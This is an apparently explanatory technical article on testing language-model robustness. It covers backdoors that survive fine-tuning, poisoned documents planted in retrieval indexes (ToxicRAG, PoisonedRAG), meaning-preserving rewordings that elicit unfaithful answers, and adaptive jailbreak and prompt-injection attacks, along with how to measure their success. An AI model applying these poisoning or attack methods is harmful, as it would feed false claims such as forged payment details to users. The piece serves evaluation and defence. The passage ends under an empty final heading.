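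A certificate guarantees that an answer won't change, even if the answer is wrong. If 45 of 50 classifiers mistake a forged invoice for a real one, the mistake has a certified radius of about 20. Certified accuracy leaves out such cases, but a median radius over all answers includes them.

The guarantee also covers only the data that was split among the models. All 500 models in the tool experiment started from the same pre-trained model. If that model contained a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, all 500 could vote for the attacker's choice, and the certified radius would still be the largest possible. The same limit applies to the label-changing attack, where the guarantee depends on the shared images being clean.

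Wang and Feizi include backdoors in the guarantee, while Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems that remain open. The calculation applies to one exact input. If a company counts the votes on a request that contains the trigger, the radius is valid for that request, and a number of planted examples within the radius can't have changed the answer. But a radius calculated for the same request without the trigger gives no protection once someone adds the trigger. The certificate also doesn't prevent an adversarial input from misleading classifiers trained on clean data.

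The basic proof also assumes a fixed training set. If a system keeps learning from its users, attackers can watch the results and adjust their poison. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates for this situation, and its tests include a simple linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a reply.

### Voting over retrieved documents

Training certificates don't cover documents a model reads when it answers, such as the forged memo about supplier payments. A similar vote can help here and needs only one model. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method by Xiang and colleagues in which the model answers from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so one poisoned passage can't influence how the model reads the others.

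Some of these guarantees have further conditions. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) proves that its defence works with high probability if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the retrieved documents. The proof also assumes that a second model, which checks whether documents contradict each other, makes few enough mistakes.

Other methods certify something less direct than a correct answer. *PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies a limit on a separate score, computed from numerical representations of the passages. In one test under a known poisoning attack, the system answered 62% of questions correctly, and the attack success rate (ASR) was only 1%. The certificate does not guarantee that 1%, and a different attack could succeed more often.

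## Poisoned documents in a search index: the ToxicRAG tests

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents fetched for each question, so a poisoned document in the search index can change its answers without any retraining. The search usually converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's, often the top five. A draft European standard includes retrieval data among the data that attackers can poison.

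Removing a poisoned document usually ends its effect on the answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted five false passages for each of 100 questions. On 90 questions, the answer contained the attacker's claim only after the poisoning. When the researchers removed the planted passages from the model's input, the claim disappeared from 87 of those 90 answers.

### Retrieval and influence

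The attack works only if the search returns the poisoned document and the model then follows it. Leaving aside cases where the model would have given the wrong answer anyway,

attack success rate (ASR) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved).

If the search returns the forged memo for 60% of questions and the model gives the memo's answer in 90% of those cases, the attack success rate is 54%. The rate is also 54% if the search returns the memo for 90% of questions and the model gives its answer in 60% of those cases. The company would need to improve the model's handling of evidence in the first case and the search in the second, so a test should measure both the retrieval rate and how often the model gives the memo's answer once it is retrieved.

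*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), whose attack later studies usually use as a benchmark, showed that matching the search and steering the model are each not enough alone. The search always returned texts that closely matched the question but made no false claim, yet the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. The search never returned texts optimised to steer the model but not to match the question, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 2% of questions. With the PoisonedRAG texts, which did both, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97%.

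Testers can also study retrieval and the model's response to poison separately. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured retrieval without generating any answers. One document was planted for each question, and one of the search methods ranked it in the top ten for all 300 questions about scientific claims. For 65% of the questions, the top ten still included genuine evidence, so the model's answer would have depended on which source it used. *TRIS* (2026) includes the opposite test, which fixes the poison at the top of the model's input so that it doesn't need to be retrieved.

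### From five documents to one

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in indexes of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 91% and 99% on three sets of questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept that limit and tested a new way of writing the text.

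Lu and colleagues took 100 questions from each of the same three sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts from several documents) and MS-MARCO (web search questions). They added one poisoned document per question to a shared index and retrieved five documents for each question. Four small models (4 billion to 8 billion parameters) answered the questions, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. A DeepSeek model judged whether each answer had adopted the false claim. They tested no defences.

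The ASR ranges below cover the four models. Every attack had one document per question, including PoisonedRAG, which normally uses five.

| Questions | Clean passages in the index | Poisoned share of the index | PoisonedRAG | Best earlier attack | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 44–47% | 30–46% | 80–83% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 22–46% | 67–70% | 74–80% |
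| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 1% | 34–43% | 58–62% | 61–63% |

The indexes were very small. Lu and colleagues indexed only the passages linked to their 100 questions, not the full Natural Questions collection of 2.7 million documents, so nearly half of the index was poison. Their retrieval measure also counts any poisoned document, even one written for a different question. By that measure, the search returned poison for 100% of the Natural Questions items, but five passages picked at random would have included poison about 95% of the time. In one test by Sung and colleagues with many poisoned questions, 97% of result lists contained some poison, but only 81% contained poison written for the question being asked.

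The MS-MARCO results are more informative because only 1% of that index was poisoned. The search returned a ToxicRAG document for 66% of the questions, and the ASR was 61% to 63%. A model is unlikely to repeat a false claim that isn't in its input, so the models must have followed the poisoned document more than 90% of the time when they received it. The search returned PoisonedRAG documents more often, for 88% of the questions, but the ASR was no higher than 43%, so those documents were much less persuasive than ToxicRAG's.

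ToxicRAG's lead over the best earlier attack is less certain. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. In the main results, ToxicRAG's ASR on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B was 88%. In a separate comparison of search models, it was 71% with the same language model, search model and stated settings. This 17 percentage point difference is about two to three times ToxicRAG's lead on Natural Questions.

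### Checking the judge against people

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. This measure gave a 97% success rate for both PaLM 2 and GPT-4, which agreed fairly well with the 98% and 92% they found by reading the replies themselves. But it also counts replies that mention the false claim in order to reject it, as a defended model may do. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve contradictions. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies both with and without the defence. When they used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed that answer, the count was 11 with the defence and 35 without it.

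Lu and colleagues therefore had good reason to use a judge, and they checked its labels against human ones. Three researchers independently labelled 100 results from each set of questions, and the majority label was used as the human label. These are the results for Natural Questions.

| | People: attack succeeded | People: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: attack succeeded | 70 | 1 |
| Judge: attack failed | 3 | 26 |

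The judge and the human majority agreed on 96 of the 100 results. Some of that agreement could be luck, because both counted most attacks as successes. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge counted 71% as successes and the people 73%, so by chance they would both say "succeeded" 0.71 × 0.73 = 51.8% of the time and both say "failed" 0.29 × 0.27 = 7.8% of the time. That makes p_e about 0.597, and

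κ = (0.96 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.90.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Sensitivity and specificity show which kind of mistake the judge makes, which kappa doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the judge detects, here 70/73 = 95.9%. Specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures, here 26/27 = 96.3%. On HotpotQA, sensitivity was 97.3% but specificity was only 80%, because the judge counted five of 25 failed attacks as successes.

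### Correcting the attack success rate

A measured ASR combines the successes that the judge detects with the failures that it miscounts:

measured ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true ASR).

Solving for the true rate gives

true ASR = (measured ASR + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For ToxicRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, this is (0.88 + 0.963 − 1) / (0.959 + 0.963 − 1), or about 91%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and gives a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. Applying this method to four of the Llama 3 8B results gives the following.

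| Questions | Attack | Measured ASR | Corrected ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | ToxicRAG | 88% | 91% | 82–100% |
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 32% | 31% | 16–41% |
| HotpotQA | ToxicRAG | 80% | 78% | 63–88% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 27% | 9% | 0–26% |

The largest change is for PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA. With a specificity of 80%, the judge would report an ASR of 20% for an attack that never worked, so most of the measured 27% could be false positives. The interval is wide because the specificity was estimated from only 25 failed attacks. To correct low ASRs precisely, testers need people to label more failed attacks.

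According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction for judge errors becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator gets close to zero. Using one set of error rates for several models also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. That assumption may be wrong, and a judge can fail badly when an attack changes the style of the outputs. In the ToxicRAG study, the same DeepSeek model wrote the poisoned documents and judged the results, so it could miss errors that a different judge would catch.

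### Why clean accuracy belongs beside ASR

A chatbot that answers "I don't know" to every question has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero for false answers, but it is useless. Testers should therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly when the index contains no poisoned documents.

Clean accuracy also shows how much damage an attack did. Zou and colleagues' PaLM 2 system answered 70 of 100 Natural Questions items correctly before poisoning. The attack then succeeded on 97 of the 100, so it must have replaced at least 67 of the 70 correct answers. Lu and colleagues don't report clean accuracy. Their judge checked that the answer given before poisoning didn't already contain the false claim, but that answer could have been wrong in some other way.

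Testers need to know how much a defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, TrustRAG cut the ASR from 62% to 5% and raised accuracy from 27% to 68%. The other 27% of answers with TrustRAG were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. In their test of another attack, Phantom, the search never returned the poisoned documents, so the system was effectively tested without an attack. It answered 99% of questions correctly without a defence and 82% with TrustRAG. The ASR was 0% in both cases, so reporting it alone would hide the drop in accuracy.

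A defence's results against single attacks may not hold against a mixture of attacks. *ShieldRAG* (2026) reports 85% to 87% accuracy and an ASR of at most 2% against three attacks tested separately, with five poisoned documents per question. When the poisoned documents came from a mixture of attacks, accuracy fell to 77% and the ASR rose to 5%.

Evaluations of defences that block suspicious documents also need to report the false-positive rate, the share of genuine documents blocked. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report this rate at the setting the defence would use in practice. It also found that detection scores depend heavily on how the testers built their poison.

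### From a fixed index to a live one

A test on a fixed index measures the ASR for only one collection of documents, and adding documents can change the result greatly. When Zhang and colleagues added more passages with correct answers to the Natural Questions index, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% with a larger addition. The ToxicRAG index had little more than one clean passage per question, so the models received little evidence against the false claims.

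Lu and colleagues tested larger HotpotQA indexes, with 1,000 to 100,000 clean documents, and ToxicRAG's attack success rate changed less than that of an earlier attack. But they filled these indexes with random documents, which compete with the poisoned documents for retrieval and may not contradict them. A company's index may gain or lose a document that does contradict them, such as a correct payment notice. The company should therefore repeat the test on a current copy of its own index, using the same questions each time, to detect when a change in the documents has made an attack easier.

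In a live index, the risk also depends on how long a poisoned document stays there. Suppose 20 employees a day ask where to pay a supplier, and the forged memo has an ASR of 90%. If someone finds the memo after one day, about 18 employees will have received the wrong account number. If it takes ten days, about 180 will have received it. A fixed-index test can estimate the ASR, but not how long the memo will stay in the index.

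Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured this exposure in a system that keeps adding documents while people search it. Checking a new document takes time, and if the system makes it searchable straight away, users may read poison before the check finishes. The researchers gave each unchecked document a deadline, after which the system hid it until it passed the check. This gives

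time visible while unchecked ≤ deadline + delay in hiding the document.

When the checks had a backlog, the deadline cut the median number of times the search returned poison from 34 to 7. Making every document wait for its check avoided this exposure completely, but clean documents then took 6.3 seconds to become searchable, compared with 3 milliseconds or less. With the deadline, some clean documents temporarily disappeared because their checks were late. The deadline also can't correct a mistaken check, so a poisoned document that the system has approved stays searchable until someone finds it.

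## Reworded questions and unreliable judges: testing adversarial inputs

Even when every document in the index is genuine, the wording of a question can make a model misreport their contents. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often this happens. They gave each model a question and the passage that answers it, then used software to search for a rewording that kept the question's meaning but led to an unfaithful answer, one that the passage doesn't support. The passage stayed the same, so poor retrieval can't explain the failures. The Princeton agent study also reworded instructions, but it averaged over harmless versions instead of looking for the most damaging one.

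In one example, GPT-5-nano listed five subsidiaries when asked for all those in a bank's latest filing, but only three when asked what the bank's subsidiary companies were, according to its most recent filing.

### Three measures of the same test

The researchers tested five small open models and five models accessed through commercial services. One set of questions covered general topics and another covered long financial filings. The third, FaithEval, uses passages with deliberately false statements, so an answer faithful to the passage may contradict what the model learned in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether each answer was faithful and whether each rewording kept the meaning.

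Clean accuracy here is the share of questions that get a faithful answer with the original wording. The other two measures are

adversarial accuracy = faithful answers to valid rewordings / all questions

attack success rate (ASR) = faithful answers that a valid rewording made unfaithful / all originally faithful answers,

where a valid rewording is one that passes the same-meaning check. Suppose a test of 100 questions has these results.

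| Original answer | Answer after rewording | Did the rewording keep the meaning? | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Faithful | Yes | 50 |
| Faithful | Unfaithful | Yes | 24 |
| Faithful | Unfaithful | No | 6 |
| Unfaithful | Faithful | Yes | 3 |
| Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Yes | 17 |

Clean accuracy is 80%, adversarial accuracy is 53% and the ASR is 24/80, or 30%. Losing 30% of the 80 faithful answers would leave 56. Adversarial accuracy is lower than that because it also loses the six questions with invalid rewordings, although it gains three that the model got wrong at first. Adversarial accuracy can also exceed clean accuracy. With one search method, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on the general questions rose from 88% to 92%, despite an ASR of 4%.

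The commercial models did worst on FaithEval. These results are from the usually more effective of the two search methods the researchers used on them.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 48% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84% | 42% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 22% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 92% | 38% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82% | 36% | 57.1% |

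On the general questions, all five models had 100% clean accuracy, and the same method had an ASR of 10% to 40%. The FaithEval figures are therefore a poor guide to how a company's chatbot would perform with truthful documents. The researchers also left out large reasoning models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

The sample was also small. The paper reports 100 questions per set, but every accuracy figure for the commercial models is an even percentage, which suggests those models were tested on 50. If so, GPT-5-mini's ASR is based on only about 36 initially faithful answers, and its 95% interval is roughly 54% to 83%.

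Some of the successes are also debatable. One original question asked for the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake, and its rewording asked for the "leading theory". The passage describes several competing theories, so MiniMax M2.1's reply that it couldn't answer was somewhat justified. Two people checked 150 examples. Of the rewordings that the judge accepted as equivalent, one person would have rejected 19% and the other 11%. Of the answers the judge marked unfaithful, they considered 25% and 13% faithful. Both kinds of judging error raise the ASR.

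Sharma and colleagues describe their method as finding a lower bound on faithfulness. But a better search might find damaging rewordings that theirs missed, so a model's true worst-case accuracy could be lower than its measured adversarial accuracy.

### What an attack test has to state

An ASR has little meaning unless the testers state what the attacker was allowed to change. In this study, the attacker could reword the question but had to keep its meaning, and could not change the passage. In a small side test with Gemma 3 1B, the ASR was 80% before the same-meaning check and 20% after it. The 20% figure is the right one for judging how the chatbot treats honest employees, but the 80% figure would be more relevant for a malicious user, who doesn't have to keep the meaning.

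Testers also need to state what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's parameters, as anyone who downloads an open model does. In a grey-box test, the attacker sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, and in a black-box test, the attacker sees only the outputs. Most outsiders attacking a company's chatbot would have only black-box access, unless the chatbot runs on an open model that they can identify and download.

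Evaluators should also report whether the attack adapts to the defence. A fixed test replays a list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). Most of the defences had an ASR near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of them. For two defences, the ASR rose from as low as 1% under a fixed set of attacks to more than 95% under an adaptive attack.

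One defence had an attack success rate (ASR) of 76% when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of any defence, because a real attacker may learn them.

A developer's own adaptive test may still be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks. A low attack success rate therefore describes only the attacks in the test. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) makes this limit explicit by defining vulnerability relative to a fixed family of attacks.

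An attacker's budget, such as the number of tries allowed, can matter as much as the method. GCG, one of the older attacks, normally makes about 256,000 queries to produce one short string, according to Nasr and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues adapted GCG to rewording and allowed it at most 6,400 candidates per question. Its ASR never exceeded 27%, perhaps partly because of the smaller budget. Nasr and colleagues instead gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their 90% is a warning about determined attackers and shouldn't be read as the share of everyday attacks that succeed.

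### Judges that do little better than guessing

Someone also has to decide which attacks succeeded, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that the usual automatic judges are bad at this in difficult cases. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard test called HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT picked out the responses that looked harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or about 22%, were harmful according to the human labels. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

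The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. It attributes the low accuracy to three shifts between the outputs developers use to check a judge and the outputs the judge assesses in an attack test.

Attack shift occurs when an attack distorts the model's writing, so a judge that has learned to recognise fluent harmful answers may have to assess garbled or rambling ones. Model shift occurs when testers check a judge on one model's responses and use it on another's, which may have a different style. Data shift occurs when the kinds of requests change, since subtle propaganda can be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

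These shifts interact, so testers can't measure each one separately and add up the effects. On direct requests for harmful content, without any attack, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score threshold for calling a response harmful didn't solve the problem. On Llama's responses to one attack, the JailJudge judge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one only 48% of the time.

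The near-chance figures apply only to responses that StrongREJECT had already rated as harmful, correctly or not. This sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so these judges would be right much more often on all the responses in an ordinary test.

### How a few errors distort the result

However, an evaluator can label most responses correctly and still give an inaccurate attack success rate (ASR). *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks. All eight agreed on 928. One evaluator, which looked for refusal phrases, matched the human label on 97% of the responses but counted 68 successes where the human annotator counted 48. Successes were so rare that a few false positives made a large difference to the rate.

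OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58 successes, which is closer to the human annotator's 48, but the two agreed on only 13. The tool's 35 misses and 45 false alarms largely cancelled out in the total, but not for each model separately, as this comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) shows.

| Who judged the responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
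| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human labels show little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 3 look safer, mainly because it missed successful requests for misinformation, although that gap could be due to chance. OpenAI Moderation makes Llama 3 look less safe, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. One person assigned all the human labels, so another annotator might have labeled some responses differently.

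False positives do much more damage when an attack makes repeated tries, because many tests count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses. If errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless responses and is almost certain to have one in 10,000. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest attack success rate of the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

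Some attacks also use a judge's scores to choose what to try next, which can lead them towards responses that fool the judge. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), one attack's success rate against the same model ranged from 6% to 88%, depending on which language model acted as the judge. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the range partly reflects differences between the attacks as well as scoring errors. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to avoid counting responses that had only fooled the judge.

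### Why one validation sample is not enough

Testers can correct an ASR for judge errors with the sensitivity and specificity formula used for the ToxicRAG results. But this works only if the judge's error rates are the same in the test as in the human-labelled validation sample.

Suppose people check a judge on ordinary responses and find a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A new attack then produces strange responses, on which the judge's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 70%. If the attack really succeeds 10% of the time, the judge will report

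0.80 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 35%.

Correcting this with the error rates from the validation sample gives

(0.35 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 35%.

The correction barely changes the estimate, which is still three and a half times the true rate. Labelling more ordinary responses would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. With the error rates for the new attack, the same formula gives the correct 10%.

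Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if attacks succeed more or less often in the test than in the validation sample, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. They acknowledge that these rates can vary with length, style or type of prompt, and suggest estimating them separately for each group of responses. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adds that the labelled sample must be large as well as representative. In its example, the corrected interval included zero, so the researchers couldn't tell which of two conditions had the higher rate.

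Estimating separate error rates takes a lot of labelling. Four models and five attacks make 20 combinations, and splitting each into six types of harm makes 120 groups. At 100 labels per group, testers would need 12,000 labels, almost twice as many as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Even then, the correction would be unstable for a very weak judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity average 55%, an error of one percentage point in the measured ASR becomes an error of ten points in the corrected ASR.

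### Better tests and their limits

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. If a judge flags at least one response for 90% of requests and its precision is 20%, the corrected ASR is 18%. The corrected ASR can be too low when a request has several flagged responses. If a request has five, and each independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 67%.

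For the same reason, the researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, it would take 13 flagged responses to be 95% sure that at least one is harmful. But this assumes the judge's errors are independent, and a judge may well repeat the same mistake on the same request. Having a person read the flagged responses would be safer.

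The researchers also published ReliableBench, a set of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Even on these, average accuracy was 70%. Because the researchers chose the requests based on the judges' results, accuracy may be lower on new responses. A model could also do well on ReliableBench and still be vulnerable to the kinds of request that the researchers left out because they were hard to judge.

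JudgeStressTest, their other dataset, is for testing judges. It contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. The judges seem to find the same responses difficult. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. This makes the dataset useful for finding weaknesses, but a score on it is a poor guide to accuracy in an ordinary test. Any comparison with the original four judges would also be unfair to them, since the researchers selected responses that those judges got wrong.

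Shared mistakes also limit how much testers can gain from having several judges vote. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were still wrong. As Maloyan notes, the usual mathematical argument for majority voting requires that each voter is right more than half the time and that voters' errors are independent.

A stated definition of harm would remove some of the disagreement. Of the 76 papers on attack tests that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five had developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Wan and colleagues used a similar rule for weapons and hacking, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. The scoring cut-off also affects the result. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% if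 scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only 5s did. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the definition, the cut-off, and the judge's exact instructions and version, and checking whether a second evaluator leads to the same conclusion.

None of these remedies finds successful attacks that the judge missed. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* read only flagged responses, because reading the rest would have cost too much. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 responses and 22 of those are harmful. If just 0.5% of the other 9,900 are also harmful, the judge has missed about 50 successful attacks, more than twice as many as it found. To estimate that number, people would have to read a random sample of the unflagged responses, but a sample of 300 would probably contain only one or two harmful ones.

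## When other people's requests change the answer

A chatbot's answer can change when the question and the documents stay the same. In the Princeton study, results varied between runs even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. One possible cause is the other requests the server is handling at the time.

### How traffic changes the rounding

For each token of an answer, the graphics processor has to read billions of parameters from memory. Reading them once for 16 requests takes little longer than reading them for one, so servers process requests in batches. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) describes the usual method, continuous batching, which is the default in the serving programs vLLM, SGLang and Ollama. The server updates the batch at every step, adding new requests while others are partway through their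 answers and removing finished ones immediately. An employee's question might share the processor with three other requests at its first token and with forty at its hundredth.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result because the computer rounds. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

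*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, shows that timing is not the main reason the same input can give different outputs. Many engineers had blamed timing because a graphics processor runs thousands of calculations at once, and the order in which they finish might determine the order of the additions. But repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

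The batch size changes the order of the additions, which affects the rounding. A large batch has enough work for all the processor's cores, so each core can calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum into pieces, gives them to several cores and then adds the partial results. Traffic determines the batch size and therefore affects the rounding. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers, but no single user controls what everyone else sends.

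The lengths of the other requests can also change the answer. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) kept the batch size fixed and changed only the requests accompanying a test prompt. They used a simple form of batching that pads every request to the length of the longest. Across all their tests, two runs of the same prompt produced identical text only 52.59% of the time.

### One thousand identical requests

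Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two completions picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical.

All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 diverged from one another at later tokens.

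A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model's next word was "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run, the next word was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

Such changes are rare for any one token, but a longer answer has more chances to include one. Once a token changes, later tokens tend to change too, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again at six requests per second. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

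### Making the answer independent of the batch

A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in its batch. If f(x, B) is the output for request x in batch B, then

f(x, B) = f(x, B′)

for all batches B and B′ that contain x. The definition in *CoRun* (2026) also requires the result to stay the same wherever the request sits in the batch.

Thinking Machines achieved this by rewriting the three kinds of operation that add up long sums, so that each adds in the same order at every batch size. With the new code, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. The new code was slower, because no single order is fastest for every batch size. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

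In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the batch-invariant modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.7 and 10 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own method, which keeps more of the fast code, took only 4% to 17% longer. Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed, then recheck them in fixed-size groups only when a request needs repeatable answers. A company could use this for audits with less slowdown for employees' other questions.

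vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes the feature as a beta that operators have to switch on. Batch invariance guarantees identical answers only while the rest of the system stays the same. When Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the type and number of graphics processors, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed the variation on that test.

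### Different answers and wrong answers

A change in wording often leaves the answer just as good, as the Feynman experiment shows. Xin and colleagues measured both kinds of change by giving SGLang 1,319 school mathematics problems eight at a time, then 64 at a time, and then all at once.

| Model | Text changed between loads | Final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
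| Qwen3-30B | 790 problems (60%) | 33 problems (2.5%) | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 problems (37%) | 16 problems (1.2%) | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

Each model gave only four more correct answers under its best load than under its worst. Some answers went from right to wrong as the load changed, but about as many went from wrong to right. Reporting only accuracy would therefore hide nearly all the variation, while reporting only changes in the text would make the system look far less accurate than it is.

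Consistent output can also be mistaken for correct output. In SGLang's batch-invariant mode, Qwen3-30B produced the same text at every load, but it got the same 84 problems wrong each time.

Small changes in the output matter more when an agent acts on it. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that each required it to choose a software function and fill in the inputs. The model made a different function call for two of the requests when the batch changed. If the function sends a payment, somebody should check whether both calls are acceptable.

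Batching can also expose real faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. In one of them, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. The company says it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load.

Other faults come from the cache, where a server stores intermediate results to avoid recalculating them. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, sent vLLM and SGLang many valid requests that overlapped in unusual ways. They found seven bugs that corrupted stored results or let them pass between requests, and the developers confirmed all seven. One bug made a model confidently give a wrong value copied from another request. Unlike rounding,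 this bug passes information between users.

### Refusals that depend on the batch

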